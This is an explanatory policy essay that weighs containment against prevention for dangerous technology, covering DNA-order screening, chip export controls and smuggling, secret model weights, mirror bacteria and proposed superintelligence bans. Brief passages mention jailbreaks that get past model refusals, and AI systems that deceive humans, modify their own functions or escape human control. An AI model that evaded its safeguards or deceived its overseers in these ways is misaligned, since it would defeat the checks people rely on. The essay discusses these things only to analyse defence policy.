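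Anthropic had announced the model in early April, so the maintainers fixed perhaps a dozen flaws a week. At that pace the 530 would take about ten months, longer than the lag AISI measured, and all 1,587 would take two and a half years. This estimate is pessimistic, since some of the reports must have been only days old by 22 May, and maintainers can find more help. Still, AI has made finding flaws much faster, and the bottleneck is now the limited number of people who can check and repair them.

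Attackers can also study a published repair to find the flaw it fixes. According to Aspen Digital, attackers now start exploiting a flaw less than a day after its disclosure, on average. The median time to fully fix flaws on the American government's list of those known to be exploited has risen from 32 days to 43. A hospital that took the median time would therefore be exposed for about six weeks, and the slowest hospitals for far longer. Many of them run old equipment that they cannot patch and would have to replace.

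Vaccines take longer still. The fastest in history, for Covid, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first approval. Nobody can start making a vaccine for an engineered virus before the virus exists. Governments can prepare factories and broad vaccines in advance, but that takes years, so containment depends much more on early warning in biology than in hacking.

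Toner concedes that the approach could fail. If AI advances so fast that several new kinds of attack become possible within a few years, on top of economic disruption and international crises, Toner does not "particularly like our chances". Even against one threat at a time, the buffer could be too short or the defences too hard to build. Toner still thinks that using the buffer well is a better bet than clamping down on access. That seems right when the alternative is a permanent ban, which fast progress would also undermine, but the argument is weaker against longer temporary restrictions. If D is much larger than L and the warning has already come, the only ways left to satisfy the inequality are to increase L or find faster defences.

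### Defence in layers

No single safeguard has to be perfect if there are several. Bernardi and colleagues sort safeguards by the point at which they interrupt an attack. Avoidance makes the harmful use rarer, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when it does. For an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, avoidance would include agreements between countries to track and prosecute hackers. Defence would include AI tools that find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them, and networks through which operators warn each other. Remedy would include backup power for hospitals, compensation for victims and regular drills in restarting the grid.

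If three layers of defense each stop half of all attacks and fail independently, only one attack in eight gets through. But layers often do not fail independently. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, gives the example of New York's airports after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. They reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed disrupted because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

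Because new threats keep arriving, Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it worked. They define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle. One of their examples of past success is the fall in pedestrian deaths in Britain, to which speed limits and safety campaigns contributed as well as greater caution.

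Kapoor and Narayanan think the history of computer security gives the strongest support for containment. The early internet made entirely new crimes possible, and worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, caused billions of dollars of damage. Society dealt with this without restricting computers. Software companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their products automatically and got better at sending out repairs. Programs that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been free to download for years, and they mostly help defenders, who know their own systems better than an intruder does. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down the biggest shopping sites.

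This precedent applies well to companies such as browser makers, which employ security teams, but less well to schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe as under-defended. The earlier tools also took more expertise to use than an AI model that can carry out an attack by itself.

Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on whether resilience measures work against AI in particular. Many of the measures are at an early stage, few have been systematically evaluated, and preparedness varies widely from region to region. Some could backfire, because tools that help defenders find flaws can also help attackers find them. One study they cite suggests that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The claim that defences "will greatly reduce the harm" therefore rests largely on analogies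 with older dangers, which are reasonable but don't show that the defences would work against AI.

According to P2P Foundation's summary of *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman proposes ten steps towards containment. Governments and companies would fund a large programme of technical safety research and open AI systems to audits. Chokepoints would slow development to give regulators and defensive technology time to catch up. Critics would build safer products, and companies would adopt forms of governance that reward more than profit. Governments would learn to build technology as well as regulate it, and would sign treaties with each other. Developers would share their failures openly in a culture that puts safety first, and popular movements would press everyone involved to follow through. The tenth step, coherence, is to make the other nine reinforce one another.

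Most of these steps concern who builds a technology and how. Only the step on effective government touches on recovering from an attack, so the list needs something like Bernardi and colleagues' remedies to be complete. Suleyman also accepts limits on openness that Kapoor and Narayanan reject. In the passage that P2P Foundation quotes, he writes that some "anti-proliferation" is necessary, including real censorship, perhaps beyond national borders, because "complete openness will push humanity off the narrow path". He admits that he is not always sure where the balance lies.

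### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

People with very different views of AI support screening DNA orders as one layer of protection. Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies, and some now make their own on benchtop machines. Companies that screen compare each order with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, screening is a form of avoidance.

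Screening of DNA orders began as a voluntary practice. Scientists built a poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, and by the mid-2000s private groups had developed screening software for DNA companies (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). In April 2024 the White House made it a condition of federal life sciences funding that researchers buy only from suppliers that follow its screening rules. A year later President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace those rules (ASPR, US health department, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

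The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of the genetic code), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test suppliers by trying to trick them. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against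 the whole institution.

The largest gap is that the rules apply only to people who take federal money. Private laboratories, companies and individuals can buy from anyone, and a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. A later president can also change the policy, since it is an executive one. NIST's work depends on funding that Congress may not provide.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, describes further problems raised by biosecurity specialists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but worried that a buyer could get around the 50-unit minimum by ordering short pieces from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules apply only in the United States and don't cover benchtop machines already in use, which the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy back. Scientists can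 also alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA from scratch, and an AI model could design a harmful protein that does not resemble anything on the list. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype that hides a watermark in AI-generated protein designs so that DNA companies could recognise them. It will not help with designs from models that leave the watermark out.

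Suppliers that merely refuse dangerous orders will not stop a persistent buyer. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, sets targets of more than 80% of suppliers screening by 2030 and 90% recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose suppliers just meet both targets, the 90% applies to those that screen, and a buyer picks suppliers at random. Each order then has a 72% chance of being caught (0.8 × 0.9), and a buyer who tries five suppliers in turn will get at least one order through about 81% of the time (1 − 0.72⁵).

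The same buyer has only a 28% chance of succeeding without triggering a report, because the first order would have to get through. A duty to report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI is therefore at least as valuable as a duty to refuse them. A buyer who knew which suppliers don't screen would avoid this risk altogether, so Monrad and colleagues also want governments to keep buyers somewhat uncertain about which suppliers screen.

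A stricter law has broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed. They have a commercial reason to support a mandate, because firms that screen now compete with firms that avoid the expense. Members of both parties have introduced bills in the House and Senate, and NTI wants Congress to merge them and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027.

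The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in Britain and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty if foreign suppliers had to follow them to sell in the United States. Such rules would not reach foreign suppliers with no American customers.

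If someone got the DNA and turned it into a working virus, the response would depend on the remaining layers of defense. Bengio and colleagues list early detection networks, contact tracing and quarantine for the outbreak, and stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and medical equipment for the recovery. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a biosecurity strategy from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), adds attribution, or finding out who was responsible, and treats it as a deterrent. Gronvall thinks screening is necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would also help against a natural pandemic.

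### Why governments underinvest in defences

A strategy that relies on building defences fails if nobody builds them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little so far, and blame the way policy gets made. A president can restrict an AI company with one order, and many people like that the burden falls on the company that created the risk. Building resilience requires a legislature to vote money, several agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities to change how they work. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the American federal government, with its many veto points, is good at this.

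Organisations outside government also have weak incentives to invest in resilience. Bengio and colleagues note that its benefits are spread so widely that no single organisation has enough reason to pay for it, and that AI developers bear only some of the cost when their products cause harm. The British AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting society's systems. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes this will fund. For comparison, OpenAI and its partners have pledged $500 billion over four years to one data-centre project, Stargate. Governments could change these incentives through tax credits, promises to buy a product once it exists, or laws that make developers pay for damage.

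The argument for containment therefore leaves a practical problem unsolved. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that a government unable to organise ordinary defences should fix that, because it will need them for every later technology. They also think relying on restrictions alone is riskier. If a single breakthrough made dangerous models cheap to train, a country that had relied on keeping them out of reach would have no other defences.

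## The argument for prevention

Containment relies on people learning from failure. Hackers shut down one hospital, and other hospitals repair their systems before the next attack. People who favour prevention worry about harms so large that nobody would get a second chance. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some capabilities would let a small group cause a catastrophe with a single use.
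2. Against some of these, no defence can be ready in time.
3. Once a capability is public, nobody can take it back.
4. So governments must stop access at the source, even at a high cost in money, freedom and lost benefits.

Hardly anyone applies this argument to all dual-use technology. The dispute is over which technologies meet the first two conditions, and whether blocking access to them is possible without unacceptable drawbacks.

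### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known version of the argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls (beneficial inventions) and grey ones (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom writes that "We can invent but we cannot un-invent", so the present strategy is to hope that the urn contains no black ball.

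Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". Suppose Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had also found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. The American government might have closed every physics department, but students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Foreign scientists would have found the same thing independently. Confiscating the materials would have failed too, because glass and metal are everywhere. In Bostrom's telling, cities burn until people abandon them. Real bombs need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make, and Bostrom attributes this to luck.

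A technology can be a black ball without being easy to use, because the more damage a single use can do, the fewer people need to be capable of it for civilisation to be at risk. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could, with the same effort, make a germ that kills billions after one release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

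Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing an attack, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

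Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is moving the world towards easy nukes. The record so far supports his view, since terrorists have killed most of their victims with guns, ordinary explosives and hijacked aircraft, and Aum Shinrikyo's germ attacks failed. But a black ball would by definition have no precedent, so the record cannot rule one out.

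### The arithmetic of many holders

The argument gets much of its force from a simple calculation. Suppose that n people or groups hold a capability, that each has a probability p of causing a disaster with it in any year, and that they act independently. The chance that none of them does so is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over t years, the exponent becomes n × t. The table uses a p of one in a million, chosen only for illustration.

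| Number of holders | Chance of a disaster in one year | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| 1 million | 63% | Almost 100% |

A million people can together be very dangerous even if each is almost certainly harmless. The formula also shows when an imperfect control is worth having. If 10,000 people would otherwise hold the capability, a control that keeps out nine in ten of them cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%. If 10 million would hold it, the same control cuts the risk only from nearly 100% to 63%, which is hardly worthwhile if even one disaster is unacceptable.

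Persuading people to be less destructive does not help much. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to cause mass destruction, would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the technology will be. If one attacker might kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, with each tenfold step equally likely, the range covers about four steps. Halving the number of attackers offsets only a doubling in the number each can kill, which is less than a third of a step, or about 8% of the range.

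The calculation's weakest assumption is that holders act independently with the same known p. The first people to hold a dangerous technology are usually vetted scientists or officials. Later holders are not, so p probably rises with n, and the formula then understates the danger of spread.

Holders also influence each other. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack in the easy-nukes world, others would think of doing the same. Copycats matter much more if devastation takes hundreds of attacks than if it takes one. Holders may also depend on the same safeguard. If a million people use an AI model that refuses to help with weapons, and someone publishes a way around the refusals, p jumps for all of them at once.

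Uncertainty about p, however, lowers the chance of disaster for a given average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the feared attack does not work at all, so that p is zero, and a 10% chance that p is ten in a million. The average is still one in a million, but with a million holders the chance of disaster is now about 10% in total, however long one waits, instead of 63% every year. Two people can therefore agree on the average risk per holder and still disagree about whether disaster is nearly certain or fairly unlikely. For a capability that nobody has yet used, most of the uncertainty is about whether it works at all, so the figures in the table are less alarming than they look. Even so, a 10% chance of killing a billion people would justify a great deal of prevention.

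### What permanent control would take

Bostrom does not think governments could stop technological development in general, and says that doing so would itself be a catastrophe. He proposes slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. For example, abandoning the laser method of enriching uranium would sacrifice at most slightly cheaper nuclear power, and would keep in place one of the main barriers to building a bomb.

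If a black ball appears anyway, only people in a particular kind of laboratory may be able to use it for the first few years. Screening those people closely would reduce the risk and gain time. Once anyone can use it, Bostrom sees watching everybody as the only general solution. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, which would total less than 1% of the world's output.

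Even this system might not be enough. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. If 8,200 people each tried to make the five-person germ alone and the system stopped 99.99% of them, an average of 0.82 would get through, and the chance of at least one getting through would be about 56%. If the system also wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag about 8.2 million innocent people, or a thousand for every real plotter.

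Bostrom adds that such a system would take years to build, while a discovery might give only hours or days of warning. A government that waits for the danger to become clear may therefore be too late. It could instead build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, though Bostrom admits that this would make oppression more likely.

Prevention also carries serious dangers. Bostrom lists several, including despots who could no longer be overthrown, majorities that leave dissenters nowhere to hide, and a world government that becomes a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured that government, it might never allow experiments that could show a better way. A permanent tyranny would also be an irreversible catastrophe, so the reasoning that supports prevention also counts against it. Bostrom does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers overall. Hanson also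 warns against relying too much on governance.

Each additional holder of a technology raises the chance of a disaster and also the chance of a leak, and a single leak is enough to defeat secrecy as a control. Prevention therefore works best with very few holders, but this gives each of them more power.

### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues aim only to keep the most dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, which is much less ambitious than a Panopticon. They argue against relying on defence because attackers have the advantage in the two fields that worry them most. A virus copies itself faster than anyone can develop a cure, and many viruses still have none. Operators of power grids and water systems may leave software unrepaired for years or decades because they cannot switch it off or its maker has gone out of business.

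They conclude from this that a technology should spread widely if it favours defenders, and should be limited if it favours attackers and the harm could be catastrophic. They leave the question open for technologies that favour attackers but whose harm stays local.

The first of the plan's three layers is tracking AI chips. Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence naming each buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would check these records against the chips in data centres, helped by cameras that reveal tampering. Software in the chips could also check their location by timing signals to several known places. A reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second cannot have come from more than 150 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. A smuggler could delay the reply to make a chip seem further away than it is, but could not make it seem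 nearer. A chip in the wrong country could then shut itself down. Other chips might need a regular renewal code to keep working, or refuse to connect to chips that are not on an approved list.

The second layer is guarding model weights. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to limit access to the weights, vet staff more thoroughly and watch for insiders who believe that AI should be free to all. They do not try to keep out a rival superpower's spies, because that could take years and would drive away foreign researchers. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues consider public release worse than theft by a superpower, and want an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model as good as an expert virologist.

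The last layer is making models refuse dangerous requests. Developers can train a model to decline, filter its inputs and outputs, and interrupt it when its internal activity suggests it is working on a weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. Virologists with a legitimate need would get fuller access after proving who they are. Governments would have to test the safeguards, and developers would be partly liable if someone used their system to make a weapon of mass destruction.

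The case for restricting AI is stronger for biology than for hacking. A single release of a pathogen can spread worldwide, while most damage from hacking stays limited, although a wrecked transformer can take years to replace. Hendrycks and colleagues also concede that frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser resists attack much better, so the attacker's advantage in hacking depends partly on how well defenders do their work.

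The chip layer rests on Hendrycks and colleagues' finding that the computing power used to train a model correlates more than 95% with its performance on standard tests. Chips are therefore a good guide to who can build the best model at a given time, but, as Toner objects, restricting them is not a lasting way to keep a fixed capability out of reach. The other two layers fail if a single developer anywhere publishes an equally capable model. Hendrycks and colleagues' emphasis on an international agreement suggests that they know this. Without one, their plan is better described as a way to gain time.

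### Proposals to ban superintelligence

Some people want to prevent anyone from ever building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Their main fear is that nobody could control it. In that case p would be high for every holder, including careful and well-meaning ones, so keeping it from terrorists would not be enough.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went further that year in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want an international authority to monitor anyone who owns more than about eight of the best chips of 2024. The threshold is low because they expect better methods to keep reducing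 the computing power that a dangerous system needs.

The proposal reached the US Congress in September 2026. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

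According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. The ban would also cover systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's Senate office, compares the prison term to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

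Defining superintelligence is a serious problem for a ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) says the version unveiled later covers systems that exceed human ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The wording matters because today's best models already match skilled people at many tasks. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits that the bill would ban. If so, the bill would require companies to withdraw products that many people rely on, which is much harder than banning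 something nobody has.

Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, opposes it in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He wants an AI agency and could accept a pause lasting years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far.

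Hendrycks and colleagues had already rejected a voluntary halt in 2025. They argued that armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and that without a way to verify compliance each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Sanders and Casar partly answer these objections by directing the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls. Roll Call reports that President Trump told the UN that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which makes an early agreement unlikely.

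An American ban on developing superintelligence would stop some of the world's most advanced developers even if no other country joined, and their Chinese competitors might slow down with nobody ahead to copy. But Chinese open-weight models trailed American ones by only four to seven months on British government hacking tests in 2026, so the ban might not delay superintelligence for long. Fortune described a bill to impose the ban as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and the bill will lapse if it has not passed when that Congress ends in January 2027.

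### Mirror bacteria

The clearest case for prevention is the mirror bacterium, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise and digest microbes with molecules that fit particular shapes, and many of these molecules would not fit a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria would not fit it either. Some nutrients have no handedness, so the bacterium could still find food.

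In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might have few natural enemies, spread through ecosystems, and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to create them and funders not to pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not real. Some signatories, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell. The group thought making one was at least a decade away and would take a large effort. Hendrycks and colleagues cite mirror bacteria as an example of a pathogen worse than anything in nature.

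Most of the argument's premises are unusually strong for mirror bacteria. A single release, deliberate or accidental, might be enough to cause widespread harm. Stockpiling antibiotics would help people, but nobody could treat every forest and field. Only a few laboratories have the necessary skills, and no army or company is waiting to use or sell the result. The main benefit would be a cheap way to make mirror-image drugs, which last longer in the body, and chemists can already make many of these without a living cell. However, nobody has observed a mirror bacterium infecting anything, so the danger is predicted from theory and experiments on separate molecules.

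The scientists' call has no legal force. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where research should stop. Many want to keep working on single mirror molecules. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose laboratory has made large mirror enzymes, argued in *Nature* that year against halting such research. The hardest case is the ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins. A mirror ribosome would be very useful for making drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

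In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* listed mirror life among its reasons for moving its Doomsday Clock closer to midnight, and noted that governments still had no plan for it. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention does not rule out creating mirror life, because it allows work on microbes for peaceful purposes. Restraint so far has been voluntary. It may well hold while the work remains difficult, but it will need legal backing before a small team can create mirror life.

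### Weighing misuse against good use

Most AI models are less dangerous than mirror bacteria but not harmless, so a policy for them needs a test whose result can vary from case to case. *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025) proposes one. It starts from the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", the idea that restricting a capability usually stops some good uses along with the bad ones. For example, a rule that stops a chatbot from writing about violence also stops it from helping a novelist with a violent scene.

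*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, an earlier summary of work by Anderljung and Hazell, explains that the tradeoff tends to get worse the earlier one intervenes. Withholding a capability affects everyone, while removing a fake image or prosecuting its maker affects few people besides the offender. Anderljung and Hazell therefore prefer to intervene late where possible. Restricting the capability itself becomes more justified when the possible harm is especially large, when later measures would not be enough, and when the restriction can be targeted, though not all three conditions have to hold.

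The test can be written as an inequality. Let H be the expected yearly harm from misuse, m the share of that harm that a restriction removes, B the yearly value of good use, and u the share of good use that the restriction destroys. The restriction is worthwhile if

m × H > u × B

Suppose an AI model is worth $10 billion a year to its users, and a rule that only verified biologists may ask it detailed questions about viruses costs 0.1% of that, or $10 million. If the rule halves the risk that someone uses the model to cause a pandemic, it pays for itself once the expected harm without it exceeds $20 million a year. For a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion, less than the International Monetary Fund's estimate for Covid, the yearly risk would only have to exceed 1 in 500,000.

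If anyone can download a similar model, the rule might remove only 1% of the risk, and it would then be justified only if the risk of the pandemic were at least 1 in 10,000. Restrictions are therefore most useful before a capability spreads, and governments should be prepared to drop them afterwards, when they mainly burden honest users.

Three cases that Anderljung and colleagues examine show that the conditions are not always met together. One is predicting new toxins, where researchers once used a drug-discovery model to generate more than 40,000 candidates, some supposedly deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The possible harm is large and the legitimate users are a fairly small group of chemists, so checking who has access looks reasonable. Automated spear phishing, which uses AI to write fraudulent emails tailored to each victim, is close to the opposite. The emails look much like ordinary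 business letters, so a model that refused to write them would also refuse many honest requests, and email filters and bank checks can catch some of the fraud later. Harmful images fall in between, because a developer can block sexual images of real people without losing much of value, but cannot enforce this on a model that users run themselves.

The test has two weaknesses. Nobody can measure the probability of an attack that has never happened, so the answer depends largely on who estimates it. The inequality also treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing everything as equal to a certain loss a thousandth as large. People who favour prevention reject that, since a society can recover from the smaller loss. They can still use the test by giving irreversible harms extra weight in H, but they should say how much, because a large enough weight would justify almost any restriction, including Bostrom's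 Panopticon.

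## Both strategies applied to AI chips and models

Since 2022 the American government and American AI companies have tried both strategies on AI. They have restricted exports of chips, kept the weights of the best models secret, given software defenders early access to a dangerous model and, for 19 days in June 2026, withdrawn two models from all users. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has stopped developers from publishing weights.

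### Export controls on chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and it restricted the machines that make them. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had explained that the United States could no longer settle for being a couple of generations ahead and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The controls are a form of containment because they were meant to keep China behind the frontier rather than to stop it from having AI.

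US export controls have always allowed China to buy some AI chips. Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market, and it fell just within the first limits. The Commerce Department banned its sale to China a year later, but DeepSeek already had enough H800s to train the model underlying R1. In December 2025 the government loosened the controls and allowed sales of the H200, a more powerful chip than any it had let China buy since 2022.

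Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15%, a fivefold gap. If capacity doubles every ten months, as Epoch AI then estimated for Nvidia's chips, that gap is 2.3 doublings, or about 23 months. The figure is rough because it includes only the computing clusters Epoch AI could find, and Chinese companies have reasons to hide theirs. In November 2026, Epoch AI compared single sites and found that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

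Export controls did not cause the whole gap. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that China's six leading AI companies earn about $11 billion a year from AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $105 billion. The Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips even in a free market, although Alibaba and ByteDance can also pay for chips with money from their other businesses.

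Chinese companies get restricted chips by renting them abroad or smuggling them in. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that these two routes supply almost half of China's AI computing power. In the rental route, a company buys Nvidia servers, installs them in Southeast Asia and lets Chinese customers use them over the internet. This is generally legal as long as neither the owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, and rented servers to Alibaba and others.

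Smuggling is harder to measure. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. A Bangkok firm reportedly received $2.5 billion worth of servers. Those servers would need more than 100 megawatts, and Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts in total. Financing documents suggest that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned servers inside China from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. By comparison, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China through legal sales.

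*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, compares the two countries' records of the same trade. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. At the recorded prices of $80,000 to $150,000 a server, the difference is 21,000 to 40,000 servers. Stewart cautions that this does not prove smuggling. Chinese customs records where goods were made, so a server that went from Malaysia to a buyer in Hong Kong and then on to China could produce the same mismatch, whether or not the second sale was legal.

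China also makes its own chips, chiefly Huawei's Ascend line. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some analysts expected several times as many, partly because Huawei had obtained processors made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through another company. Grunewald cites a report that one set of Chinese companies smuggled about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into the country, more than Kessler's maximum for Huawei's output that year. Countries that wanted centrifuges had to choose between building their own and buying them secretly, but China is rich enough to do both with chips.

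If Grunewald's estimate is right, closing the rental and smuggling routes would roughly halve China's computing power. At ten months per doubling, that means the leaks have shortened the American lead by about ten months.

Despite a two-year gap in computing, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trailed the leading models by only four to seven months on AISI's hacking tests. American companies use much of their computing power to serve customers and try out ideas, while a developer that wants to match last year's best model needs only one good training run. That developer also knows the goal is possible and, from published research, roughly which methods work.

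### Secret weights and distillation

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on their own servers. This is a prevention strategy for the weights, which the companies intend never to let out. Hosting the models also lets the companies see what customers do and ban accounts, which they couldn't do if customers ran the models on their own computers. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026.

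Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't stop a rival from training on its answers. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many prompts covering the skills it wants, records the replies, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model picks up much of the stronger model's behaviour. Working out how to produce good answers is the expensive part, and the stronger model's developer has already paid for it.

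In February 2026 Anthropic, which does not sell to customers in China, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach, so each account might look ordinary on its own. The replies are also cheap. If each were 2,000 tokens long, at $25 per million tokens, all 16 million would cost $800,000.

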